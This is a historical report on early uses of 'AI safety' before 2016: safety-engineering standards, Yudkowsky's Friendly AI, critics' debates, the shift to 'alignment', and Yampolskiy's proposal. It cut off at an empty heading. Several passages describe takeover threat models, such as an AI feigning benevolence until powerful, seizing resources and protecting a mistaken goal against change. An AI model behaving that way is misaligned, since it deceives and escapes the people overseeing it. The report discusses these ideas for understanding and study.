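# Early uses of "AI safety" before 2016: Friendly AI, safety engineering and beneficial AI

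## Safe AI as an engineering problem: expert systems and robots before 2010

"AI safety" is now the common name for the research field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Before 2016 the term had no settled meaning. Several groups worked on overlapping problems under different names, and some people whose work now looks like AI safety never used the term. This report examines who did use it before it named a field, and what they meant by it.

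The oldest source of the idea of AI safety is safety engineering, the discipline of finding a system's hazards and reducing the risk of harm to an acceptable level. It deals mostly with safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people, or damage property or the environment. The usual examples are nuclear reactors, cars and aircraft, as in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

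Other writers worried about machines that did not yet exist. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Many thought AGI might lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) coined "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that is benevolent towards humanity and stays so as it rewrites itself. SIAI began in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering", a science of building intelligent systems that their makers can show to be safe even if the systems improve themselves.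 The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "control problem" for the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers want. In 2014, MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell began using "alignment" for the problem of giving AI the goals people intend. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, meaning AI that works reliably as intended and benefits society. Meanwhile, researchers in machine ethics studied how to make machines reach morally acceptable decisions.

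### What engineers mean by "safe"

In safety science, "safety" has a fairly exact meaning. Fearnley and Habli (2025), who argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the concept has since broadened, give the dominant definition as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely reduce it to zero, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable, and the answer differs between industries. That judgment also applies only to a given setting and purpose. For example, a crane that is safe on a building site need not be safe in a schoolyard.

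"Safety" can have three meanings when used with "AI". It can mean that an AI system is itself safe to use, which is what most of the engineers below had in mind. It can also mean that AI helps make something else safe. Zerkani and Baker (1994) used it this way in *Artificial Intelligence In Safety Engineering*. With the accidents at Piper Alpha, Chernobyl and Bhopal fresh in memory, they looked at how AI could help engineers design safer systems, especially when setting the requirements. The third meaning is protecting humanity from very capable AI. Anyone who looks for early uses by searching for the words alone will mix these meanings up. For example, Zerkani and Baker's title differs only by the word "in" from the name Yampolskiy later chose for something quite different.

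### Expert systems

Concern about the safety of AI in use developed around expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge, written as rules, to tasks such as diagnosis. John Fox, a cognitive scientist who built medical AI at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in Britain, noted the concern early in *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990), which pointed to medicine and industrial process control, where a decision may be urgent and the information incomplete. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) similarly called for checking such programs carefully because a bad one can cost its users money or cause human suffering.

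In 1995 the engineer M. G. Rodd published an article titled "Safe AI: is this possible?", which Yampolskiy later cited. An M. Rodd from Britain also sat on the programme committee of *SAFECOMP '93* (1993), a conference about computers in railways, medicine and power generation. The words "safe AI" first make sense in that setting, among people who had to approve equipment. Ruess and Burton used almost the same title for *Safe AI* (2022), which describes safety engineering as moving from deterministic systems in well-defined settings to learning systems in largely unpredictable ones.

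Nordland (2004), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Safe?*, pointed out that some systems receive feedback on their past behaviour and change how they react to the same input. This is a serious problem for anyone who must approve a railway controller, because a correct response during testing no longer implies the same response in service. Nordland, at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, cites the European standard for railway software.

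Fox came closest to a constructive answer. In the early 1990s he set up the RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) project to find a general architecture for autonomous agents that people could trust to decide and act as safely as a competent human. In *John Fox on AI safety*, a 2014 MIRI interview, he said the project came from worries that programmers might make mistakes, that the system's medical knowledge might lead to bad practice, and that doctors who relied on the system might lose the skill to overrule it.

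Fox and Subrata Das then wrote *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book on AI in hazardous applications that combines conventional software engineering with a method for building intelligent systems. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), a message to a mailing list of AI researchers, Fox recommended the book as a treatment of the technology's risks as well as its benefits. *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Fox and Thomson, lists what safety required in practice: rigorous software engineering, quality control of the medical content, documentation that outsiders can review, and explicit management of hazards while the system runs. The last requirement is unusual because the running program does part of the work of spotting danger, instead of leaving it all to the designers.

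### What IEC 61508 said about AI

Fox and Thomson saw no generally accepted standard for clinical software, but industrial control had one in IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the software part of this standard in December 1998. It covers functional safety, which the IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* explains as the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electronic safety systems working correctly. The standard grades safety functions by "safety integrity level", or SIL, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and rates software techniques at each level.

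The standard's warning about AI concerns its use in keeping other equipment safe, not AI in general. The final draft, IEC (1997), lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" with no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A companion volume, IEC (2000), explains that the entry covers AI programs that forecast or correct faults and support maintenance and supervision. It also refers readers to a warning that safety-related systems should normally discard faulty data and not try to repair it. Developers may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they write down their reasons and agree them with the assessor. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, interprets the standard more broadly, as advising against any AI above SIL 1.

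Rules that never mention AI arguably restrict it more than rules that do. The IEC's procedure forbids changing validated software without an authorised request that names the hazards affected, an analysis of the impact, and a return to the relevant phase of development. A program that learns by rewriting its own rules in service breaks this procedure each time it does so.

Evidence from past use has a similar problem. If software has a chance *p* of failing on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engineers can claim a failure rate below *p* with confidence *C* once (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 1 − *C*, which takes about −ln(1 − *C*)/*p* runs for small *p*. The IEC's figures fit this formula: 300 runs for a rate under one in a hundred at 95% confidence, and 690,000 for one in 100,000 at 99.9%. But the runs count only if the specification stays unchanged and the pattern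 of use is known. If software alters its own behaviour, the count would seem to restart from zero.

In the autumn of 2000, Ken Frith asked a mailing list on safety-critical systems how anyone could give assurance for a system that can change itself as it learns. Chris Harper, then a doctoral student in robotics, collected the replies. *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* repeats the list's advice for anyone facing the problem immediately, which was to remove the AI from the design, to constrain it with conventional components if the customer objected, and to leave the project if that could not work. IEC 61508 includes one such constraint, the "safety bag", a separate computer that ensures the main one acts safely, even if not correctly.

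Harper also explained why mathematical proof would not solve the problem. A formal method can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes safe behaviour. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 overran the runway at Warsaw after its brakes and spoilers were delayed, as designed, until the aircraft's weight had settled evenly on the wheels. Harper thought this logic was right, since braking on unevenly loaded wheels can send an aircraft off the side of the runway, and mainly blamed wrong wind information from air traffic control. Whether the cause was the wind information or a flaw in the requirements, a proof about the code would not have found it. Peter Ladkin, who took part in the 2000 debate, still described the verification of machine-learning components as an open question in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024).

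### Robots and software agents

Researchers who developed planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions towards a goal, tried to build safety into the machine itself. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being, whatever its orders. Weld and Etzioni imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

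They define an agent as safe if it guarantees to abide by the "dont-disturb" constraints its user gives it. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the *j*-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* and every instance of C, whenever C holds in W₀ it also holds in Wⱼ. The agent may not create new violations but need not repair old ones. These constraints override orders, which in turn override the weaker "restore" constraints that cover tidying up afterwards.

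In their worked example, a software agent is told to bring disk use below 90%, but every file must either stay on disk or be on backup tape.

1. The planner considers deleting a file, paper.tex, and compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint. The test returns a condition: the deletion does harm if paper.tex is not on tape.
2. The planner checks whether it can *disavow* the harm, because the effect was already true at the start. It was not, since the file exists.
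3. It checks whether it can *confront* the harm, by preventing a condition on which the bad effect depends. Deletion has no such condition.
4. Two options remain. The planner can *evade* the harm by copying the file to tape, or *refuse* the action and look for another way to free space.

The test takes little computation, which was much of the reason for using it. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a full numerical model of harm but set the idea aside, partly because the planner might then have to compare every possible plan. To keep computation low, they made strong assumptions: the agent knows everything relevant, its actions have predictable effects, and nothing else in the world changes. They said they did not know whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm.

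In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), which Yampolskiy also later cited, Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory took up their challenge for agents that learn. Her agents follow plans in the form of finite-state automata, diagrams of states with rules for moving between them. A model checker searches every state the plan can reach to determine whether a required property holds, and gives a counterexample if it does not. Gordon calls a way of learning "safe" for a class of properties if it can never destroy a property in that class that held before.

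She illustrates the scheme with two planetary rovers and a lander. One rover collects samples and passes them to the other, which carries them to the lander, which transmits data to Earth. In this example, the designers require that the second rover never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting. They combine the three plans into one joint plan and check it before launch. On the planet, a rover then adapts its plan to something unexpected. If that kind of change has already been proved safe, the rover carries on. Otherwise the software rechecks the joint plan, and if the check fails, it tries a different change or makes a repair. The check must be fast because it happens in the field, and the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of agents. One of Gordon's shortcuts ran up to half a billion times faster than checking from scratch. The scheme answers Frith's question, but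 only for properties that people can state in advance over a finite model.

### Fox and MIRI in 2014

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, brought the engineering and superintelligence senses of "AI safety" together when he interviewed Fox. He opened by describing Fox as someone who had spent years on "AI safety issues". Fox talked about safety, ethics and risk but did not use the phrase "AI safety". One conversation is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the titles above, where Rodd used "safe AI" and Fox used "safe expert systems". The engineers called particular systems safe, and the use of "AI safety" as the name of a whole subject came, at least in this interview, from MIRI's side.

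Fox's main argument was that AI researchers owe a duty of care similar to that of drug and medical equipment makers, who must show that their products work and are safe before they can sell them. He reasoned that AI can also hurt people through poor engineering or misuse. Fox had once expected the field to accept this duty, but he told MIRI that the expectation had been naive because suppliers cared about winning customers and safety took "a back seat". He concluded that AI would probably need regulation like that of the pharmaceutical industry.

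The comparison is persuasive for a dosing program but weaker for more general systems, because a drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated use. Fox took a similar view of AGI. He thought standard techniques were probably sufficient for simple household or hospital robots. One such technique is HAZOP, a structured review in which a team works through the ways a process could deviate from its design. But those techniques depend on designers foreseeing hazards, and a general system would meet hazards they could not foresee. Fox called himself optimistic, yet he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing methods could guarantee the safety of a clinical superintelligence, let alone of an AGI working in many domains. He allowed that guarantees might be impossible in principle.

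### Four test cases

Four invented cases will serve to compare the engineering notion with its later rivals:

- (a) a clinical adviser whose faulty rules recommend a harmful dose;
- (b) a robot that injures a bystander while following its instructions;
- (c) a self-improving system that passes every test and later pursues an unintended goal;
- (d) a system that does exactly what a malicious owner wants.

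Case (a) is the kind of problem Fox and Das mainly address. The harm is to health, and the hazard has a name. The known remedies are to review the medical rules, limit doses, and add a monitor that blocks dangerous advice. Proving that the code applies the rules correctly would not help, because the rules themselves are wrong.

The robot in (b) is just as plainly unsafe, even though it is obedient, because the definition depends on harm. Preventing the injury is harder than classifying it, since Weld and Etzioni assume in their planner that only the robot moves, and a bystander moves too. An engineer would add sensors, barriers and an emergency stop, then ask whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

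For (c), the definition still works but the methods fail. The system is unsafe if it hurts people, but its clean test record describes an earlier version. Gordon's rechecking comes closest to a remedy, provided that someone can write "keeps the intended goal" as a property of a finite model and that the system cannot alter the checker. Nobody in this literature showed how to write that property. The advice on Harper's mailing list would be to isolate the system or refuse to build it.

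Case (d), a system that poisons a water supply for its owner, fits worst. It causes harm by any measure, so it is unsafe under the bare definition. But functional safety is about equipment working correctly, and this equipment does. Weld and Etzioni's agent would refuse a harmful order only under constraints that its user supplies, and a malicious owner can leave them out. Fox's duty of care does extend to misuse, but it would have to work through manufacturers and regulators, because nothing in the machine's own design would stop the owner.

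## Friendly AI: the Singularity Institute's term, 2000 to 2014

At SIAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for his project of making AI safe through its own goals. He wanted safety to come from those goals, rather than from the safeguards and testing that safety engineers use, because he expected AI to become far more intelligent than the people guarding it.

### From a mailing list to *Creating Friendly AI*

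Yudkowsky was using the term "Friendly AI" by the autumn of 2000. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians mailing list that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had heard his talk on Friendly AI to no visible effect. Minsky worried that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out to prevent interference. Yudkowsky thought this was only an early stage of the problem. He also disagreed with Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who expected a Friendly AI to gain intelligence slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was more likely, and wanted designers to prepare for one regardless.

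He had started writing a "small subpaper" on the subject that September. The draft he circulated in April 2001, with the message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was twice as long as the paper it was meant to accompany. The finished version came out on 15 June.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require any particular mechanism, such as a copy of human friendship instincts. It also covers systems far beyond human level, which limits the designer's options. A safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false will eventually fail, and Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a system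 by force.

More than half of the document deals with how to design the AI's goals. Yudkowsky did not think a list of rules would work, because the right action often depends on facts the rules' author does not have. He imagined a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A traffic controller with a fixed rule will be wrong if the facts favour the other side, but one that aims to reduce accidents can choose a side based on the evidence. He therefore required that a Friendly AI should not need explicit instructions for every situation. Even a ban on killing has hard cases, such as a doctor whose dying patient asks for a lethal injection.

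Yudkowsky also answered sceptics who say that any short statement of a goal can go wrong. In one story about such a failure, an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, killing everyone in the process. He replied that the story is disturbing only because everyone who hears it already knows that the result is unfriendly. If an AI fully understood the judgment people use here, designers might not need to compromise. But an AI could predict exactly what people would call friendly and still pursue something else, so the design also has to make that judgment part of the AI's goals.

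### A new target in 2004

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) changed what a Friendly AI should aim at. He began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

Yudkowsky proposed extending this to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agree. He named three things that make the result less trustworthy: "spread", when the outcome is unpredictable; "muddle", when a person's wishes contradict each other; and "distance", when the person today would find the extrapolated wish hard to understand. A strong, clear preference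 held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Steering humanity towards a specific future would require more agreement than preventing one. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

Friendliness, previously a kind of behaviour, was now defined as the output of a procedure. This change avoids having to write down human values, but it creates a problem of authority. Yudkowsky said that a person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people do this badly and are too fond of running each other's lives. He held that different precautions apply to an AI. That may be right if its predictions are much better, but the people affected would struggle to check them.

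Yudkowsky thought that keeping a well-specified goal constant in a self-modifying system was relatively straightforward in theory. He considered it harder to choose something good for the AI to do, and hardest to design a framework for the goal that would not wipe out humanity by accident. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

The essay opens with a "misleading terminology alert" about the words "Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

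### The argument in 2010

In 2010, SIAI produced a short case for outsiders, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues. It defined Friendly AI as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". The 2001 definition had been about actions rather than motivations. The paper also briefly mentioned "AI safety technologies", which the institute had begun to research.

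They argued that an AI could threaten people without malice, because people need scarce resources for which it may have other uses. They dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction. If a superintelligence could harvest all the available energy, and its goals gave it a better use for that energy than keeping people alive, human survival would become unlikely. Such an AI might also pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. The argument assumes that the AI has a goal that more resources always serve better, and enough power to take them. To explain how it would gain that power, they relied on a fast intelligence explosion, though they admitted that diminishing returns could slow it and that its rate was hard to estimate.

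They hoped to guarantee what an AI tries to do, though not what results. Nobody could tell just by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. An AI can learn from a failed tactic and try again, which limits the damage, but a failed change to its own code may be permanent. They imagined an AI making a million changes to its code in a row.

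If a system makes a million independent changes, each with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance that all of them go well is only about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a risk per change of about one in 100 million, far below what ordinary testing could establish. This also helps explain why the Singularity Institute wanted something close to proof. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because chess has an exact definition of winning and programmers wrote the search themselves. "Benevolent" has no such definition, and if a system learns its aims, an inspector may not be able to read them from any line of its code.

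The institute used an analogy with Gandhi to explain why a self-modifying AI would keep its goal. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. Formally, an agent with goal *U* judges a rewrite that would give it goal *V* by how much *U* it expects to result. It accepts only if E[*U* | pursue *V*] is greater than E[*U* | keep *U*], which will rarely be true. The argument is sound for such an agent if the agent correctly predicts what the rewrite will do, a condition the institute stated. But a system that acquired the wrong goal early would have the same reason to protect it, so stability helps only if the designers have already got the goal right.

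The last part of the case is that this is hard, because human values are complicated in ways that introspection does not reveal, and they change over time. An AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore suggested that an AI might learn values by observing and questioning people, and then work out what they would want after more reflection. The slavery example is a good argument against fixed rules, but it does not show how an AI should distinguish moral improvement from mere change.

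### How Friendly AI differs from its neighbours

Friendly AI overlaps with machine ethics, and Yudkowsky's traffic controller could be an example in either field. He also required the machine's disposition to last while it redesigns itself and surpasses its makers. The institute wanted an AI that prefers to be Friendly, and rejected a separate conscience module that restrains an AI against its preferences.

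Friendliness also differs from harmlessness. A machine that does nothing is harmless, but it fails the 2001 definition because it benefits no one.

The four test cases show where the term "Friendly AI" is useful. The clinical adviser in (a) mostly falls outside it, because a program that applies dosing rules does not make real-world plans to achieve goals. The term adds nothing to a review of those rules.

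In (b), the robot injures a bystander while following instructions. If the robot is advanced enough for the term to apply, its action is unFriendly by the 2001 definition. Under the 2010 wording, the answer depends on why the injury happened, because a robot with benevolent motivations could still injure a bystander it failed to see.

Yudkowsky had the self-improving system in (c) in mind from the start. In the Friendly AI account, the fault is an unintended goal, and passing tests is poor evidence that a system has no such goal, since a system with one may behave well until it is powerful. Friendly AI did not include a working method for preventing the fault.

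In (d), a system obeys a malicious owner perfectly. Engineers could call it reliable, but it is not Friendly, and an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes would refuse the owner's malicious orders. However, the owner may be the one who decides what kind of AI to build.

### Who chooses the goals?

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the institute had ignored the part politics must play in creating "safe AI". He expected the most powerful systems to run on computers costing billions of dollars. The companies and governments that owned them would give them their own values, which were profit for companies and political and military power for governments. Hibbard argued that only a public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency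 to monitor development. He added that SIAI had set no rigorous standards for words such as "good" and "mistaken", so owners could define them to suit themselves. He also objected that the full definition of friendliness required the AI to analyse the minds of most humans, which only a superintelligence could do, so programmers would choose its values until then.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, saying that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who could give an AI any chosen values could also give it values representative of humanity, and that those who tried to build one for narrow ends would not understand the problem well enough to succeed. He doubted that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe, and said he could not yet write rules that would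 protect a project whose researchers lacked deep understanding. He conceded that his theory was incomplete. On the early values, he replied that a young Friendly AI should not be acting in the real world at all.

Yudkowsky's doubts about regulation were reasonable in 2003, when nobody knew what an inspector should look for. His answer about power is much weaker. He assumed that the skill needed to control an AI comes with the wish to use it fairly, and offered little support for this beyond finding the alternative hard to believe. Much of the dispute depended on how fast AI would improve. If it improves gradually and many organisations have it, the owners and regulators Hibbard wrote about matter a great deal. Yudkowsky was thinking of a first system that rapidly leaves all others behind, and said that he might dismiss slower kinds of AI as ordinary politics.

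### Would the goals last?

Other critics doubted that designers could fix an AI's goals. In the undated abstract *Robot Ethics*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather argued that an AI able to change its own programming might alter some goals to pursue others. If its nature were alien to ours, they argued, an inserted directive to feel sympathy for humanity would be among the first it removed. They proposed building artificial agents with a nature like ours and treating them as social equals, but admitted that this would not guarantee good behaviour.

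The Gandhi argument is a partial reply, because the institute wanted benevolence to be the AI's aim, not a directive inserted into a mind that already had other aims. But the objection still applies to any system with competing goals, including people and quite possibly AI. The institute's position was also close to the proposed remedy, since its 2010 paper listed emulations of human brains as one possible route to safe AI.

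Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, defined intelligence in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) as adapting to an environment while having insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system derives new goals from experience, and these need not follow logically from the goals its designers gave it. Wang argued that safety would therefore depend mainly on education, which could not guarantee it, just as no one can ensure that parents only have babies who will never become criminals. He also pointed out that people rarely agree on goals, and that a system with agreed goals can still do damage through ignorance. He rejected working out safe AGI before AGI itself, because a theory of how to educate a system would require knowing how the system works.

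Muehlhauser replied that experience would change an AI's instrumental goals, the ones it adopts as means, but that an advanced AI would have reason to preserve its final goals. He took this argument from Bostrom, who reasoned that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. The argument is conclusive only for agents that already have stable final goals, and Wang denied that an AGI would be such an agent. Muehlhauser was more convincing when he said that some work, such as finding out what humans want, did not need to wait. He admitted that Friendly AI "looks impossible right now", but thought it might be the only way to secure a good future.

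By April 2012, Muehlhauser, the head of the institute, was using "AI safety" for a body of work that included "Friendly AI" as one approach. He recommended speeding up "AI safety research" and slowing "AI capabilities research".

### Was the danger likely?

Goertzel had once held the title of director of research at SIAI, which helped to fund his OpenCog project, and he was still an adviser when he criticised it publicly. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, described the idea as the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises:

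- a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans;
- human values are fragile, so roughly human values may not be good enough;
- a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is fairly likely;
- a hard takeoff from anything but a provably Friendly design would probably produce an AGI with no respect for humans' right to exist.

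Goertzel thought the first was plausible but doubted the rest. In the full text, which IEET carried, he said that human values had changed greatly over time and seemed robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. More generally, he objected that showing that something frightening is possible does not show that it is likely. This was a fair criticism of SIAI's writing. In its own paper from that year, the institute mostly described what AI "could" or "might" do, which justifies research but not near-certainty of disaster.

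He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on assumptions about physics that may turn out to be wrong, and on a precise definition of "Friendliness" that nobody had. He suspected that any system intelligent enough to matter, running on realistic hardware, would be partly unpredictable. Goertzel and Yudkowsky both thought human values were too complex to write down. Yudkowsky concluded that developers must solve this problem before building AGI, but Goertzel concluded that they could only learn the answer by building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying how those systems behaved.

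That plan is sensible if early systems remain weak enough to study. Goertzel thought they would, but said he could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with any confidence, and his experiments would be dangerous if he was wrong. He was more worried about malicious people misusing early AGI, which is test case (d) again. The two sides were closer than the post suggests. Before debating their differences in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel listed beliefs they shared, including that AGI could threaten human existence and would need careful effort to go well.

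### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

The Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, dropped the term "Friendly AI" in the autumn of 2014. The term still appeared in a draft of its research agenda on 23 October, but "aligned AI" had replaced it by 20 November. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later recalled that both the institute and Stuart Russell wanted a new term because the field was becoming established, and that both disliked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, and MIRI liked it. MIRI preferred "AI alignment" to "value alignment" so that people would not mistake learning human values for the whole problem.

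The dates are better established than the rest of Bensinger's account. His colleague Nate Soares skimmed a version of it and said that it did not quite match his own memory. Someone who later asked Russell reported that he denied coining the name. The phrase "value alignment" had also appeared in a little-cited 2002 conference paper.

According to Bensinger, the new word hid an old misunderstanding, in which Russell took Friendly AI to mean giving an AI good goals, while MIRI meant getting good behaviour by any technical means, including limits on what the AI could do. This fits Russell's comment for the online magazine Edge, where he connected value alignment with robots that infer what people want by watching them, for example as they make coffee in the morning. But Russell was hardly to blame, since in 2010 the institute itself had defined Friendly AI by the AI's motivations.

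Yudkowsky also objected to the name "AI safety". In *AI alignment*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that the term understates how far alignment should be part of building an advanced AI. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that do not fall down. People often repeat this passage without giving its author or date. Yudkowsky created the page on 26 March 2015 and last updated it on 27 January 2017. Early versions, which called the subject "value alignment theory", lack the bridge comparison, so he probably added it later. Russell made the same point in January 2017, in slides from the Future of Life Institute (2017) in which a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and does not add that they stay up.

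The comparison with bridges is only partly right. Strength is part of designing a bridge, but industries with dangerous equipment also have separate safety standards, independent assessors and devices such as the safety bag in IEC 61508. There is also a practical case for the older word, "safety". *Branding*, an essay in favour of "AGI safety", points out that engineers, politicians and military leaders already understand it, while "alignment" means little to them at first. "Safety" also covers work that is not exactly alignment, such as confining an AI or restricting it to limited tasks.

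## AI safety engineering: Yampolskiy's proposal and the claim to have coined the phrase

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville shared the Singularity Institute's worry about self-improving AI but called his remedy "safety engineering". He presented it on 4 October 2011 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, according to PT-AI's *Program* (2011). In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, subtitled "Why machine ethics is a wrong approach", he called it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or have rights, and proposed a science of safety engineering for intelligent agents instead. He also challenged researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe even under recursive self-improvement.

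A year later, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox set out the reasoning at length in an expanded version, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, is not the John Fox who built medical expert systems.

### The case against machine ethics

The argument of Yampolskiy and Fox runs roughly as follows:

1. Most papers on machine ethics debate which human moral theory to build into a machine, and they have in mind machines of human ability or less.
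2. A human-level AI would probably soon become superhuman, because it could continue its engineers' work on its own software. Its mind need not resemble a human one.
3. No set of rules covers every situation, and an AI smarter than its makers could get around the rules.
4. Law and trade keep people cooperative, but they would not restrain a machine that can resist punishment and needs nothing people can offer.
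5. Greater intelligence does not by itself bring concern for human welfare.
6. Safety must therefore come from the machine's goals, and people should trust its moral judgments only if they are confident in them, "preferably with mathematical certainty".

In the fourth step, Yampolskiy and Fox answer the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that people could live well beside far more capable robots as long as the robots respected property rights. They reply that a state's laws mean little to a single intelligence more powerful than the state. This is right about one dominant machine, but Hanson imagined many robots using the same law to keep the peace among themselves, which would give each a reason to uphold it. The fifth step relies on AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent that can have any reward function. AIXI shows that intelligence without morality is conceivable,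 but not how likely developers are to build it.

They also rejected testing a machine's morals by asking it questions, because a machine could correctly predict how people would answer without caring about morality. And people often fail to meet their own moral standards, so a machine that imitated them perfectly would be a poor guardian.

Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* gives the machine ethicists' reply that designers cannot always foresee how a system will act in new circumstances, so safety requires machines to become moral reasoners. *Machine Ethics*, an overview of the field, quotes a similar argument that a system meant to minimise harm must consider possible harms when it chooses what to do. This is persuasive for a robot that looks after elderly people, and Yampolskiy and Fox concede most of it. They wanted an AI to serve all human values at once, which requires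 it to weigh those values against one another and so make ethical decisions. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tackled the same problem under the name "machine ethics", which Yampolskiy had rejected.

Yampolskiy and Fox argued separately that machines should be denied rights unless they have the characteristics that give humans their moral status. They advised designers to leave those characteristics out, so that a machine built as a tool would not want freedom or feel pain. They added that giving human rights to minds that anyone can easily duplicate would break a political system designed for humans. Leaving those characteristics out is reasonable design advice, but it does not settle what people would owe to a machine that suffers anyway. Yampolskiy and Fox counted the possibility of such suffering among their reasons for restricting AGI experiments.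 Their abstract is milder than Yampolskiy's from 2011, since it objects only to giving rights to "all intelligent machines".

### From proving safety to keeping values

In 2011 Yampolskiy asked for systems that can prove themselves safe, but in 2012 he and Fox asked instead for systems with human-friendly values "that they provably retain". They said any safety mechanism in the first design should still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. They thought a constraint on behaviour could not do this, because a superintelligent agent could probably outwit it, so the AI would have to want to cooperate. Ideally, each version would also produce a proof that it and its next upgrade were safe, which outsiders could check.

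Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal was very close to Friendly AI. They repeated the story of Gandhi and the pill and used "Friendliness" as a technical term, but they added a distinction between two kinds of AI. Designers who modelled an AI on the human brain would have to protect its humane values from corruption, while those who built one from scratch would first have to define its goals.

They took less from safety engineering than the name "AI safety engineering" suggests. They cited Gordon's work on adaptive agents as an early contribution and wanted trained "AI safety engineers" to act as reviewers. But they cited no safety standards or hazard analysis textbooks. They also did not grade risks by likelihood and severity, or ask how much risk is acceptable, the central question in the engineers' definition.

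They modeled oversight on the boards that review research on human subjects and on the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA. Similar boards would decide whether an AI project was narrow, like mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to AGI. Projects that might lead to AGI would face supervision, funding limits or a ban. The plan depends on reviewers being able to tell the two kinds of project apart in advance, which is difficult if a method developed for one narrow task turns out to work for many others.

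### What would the proof prove?

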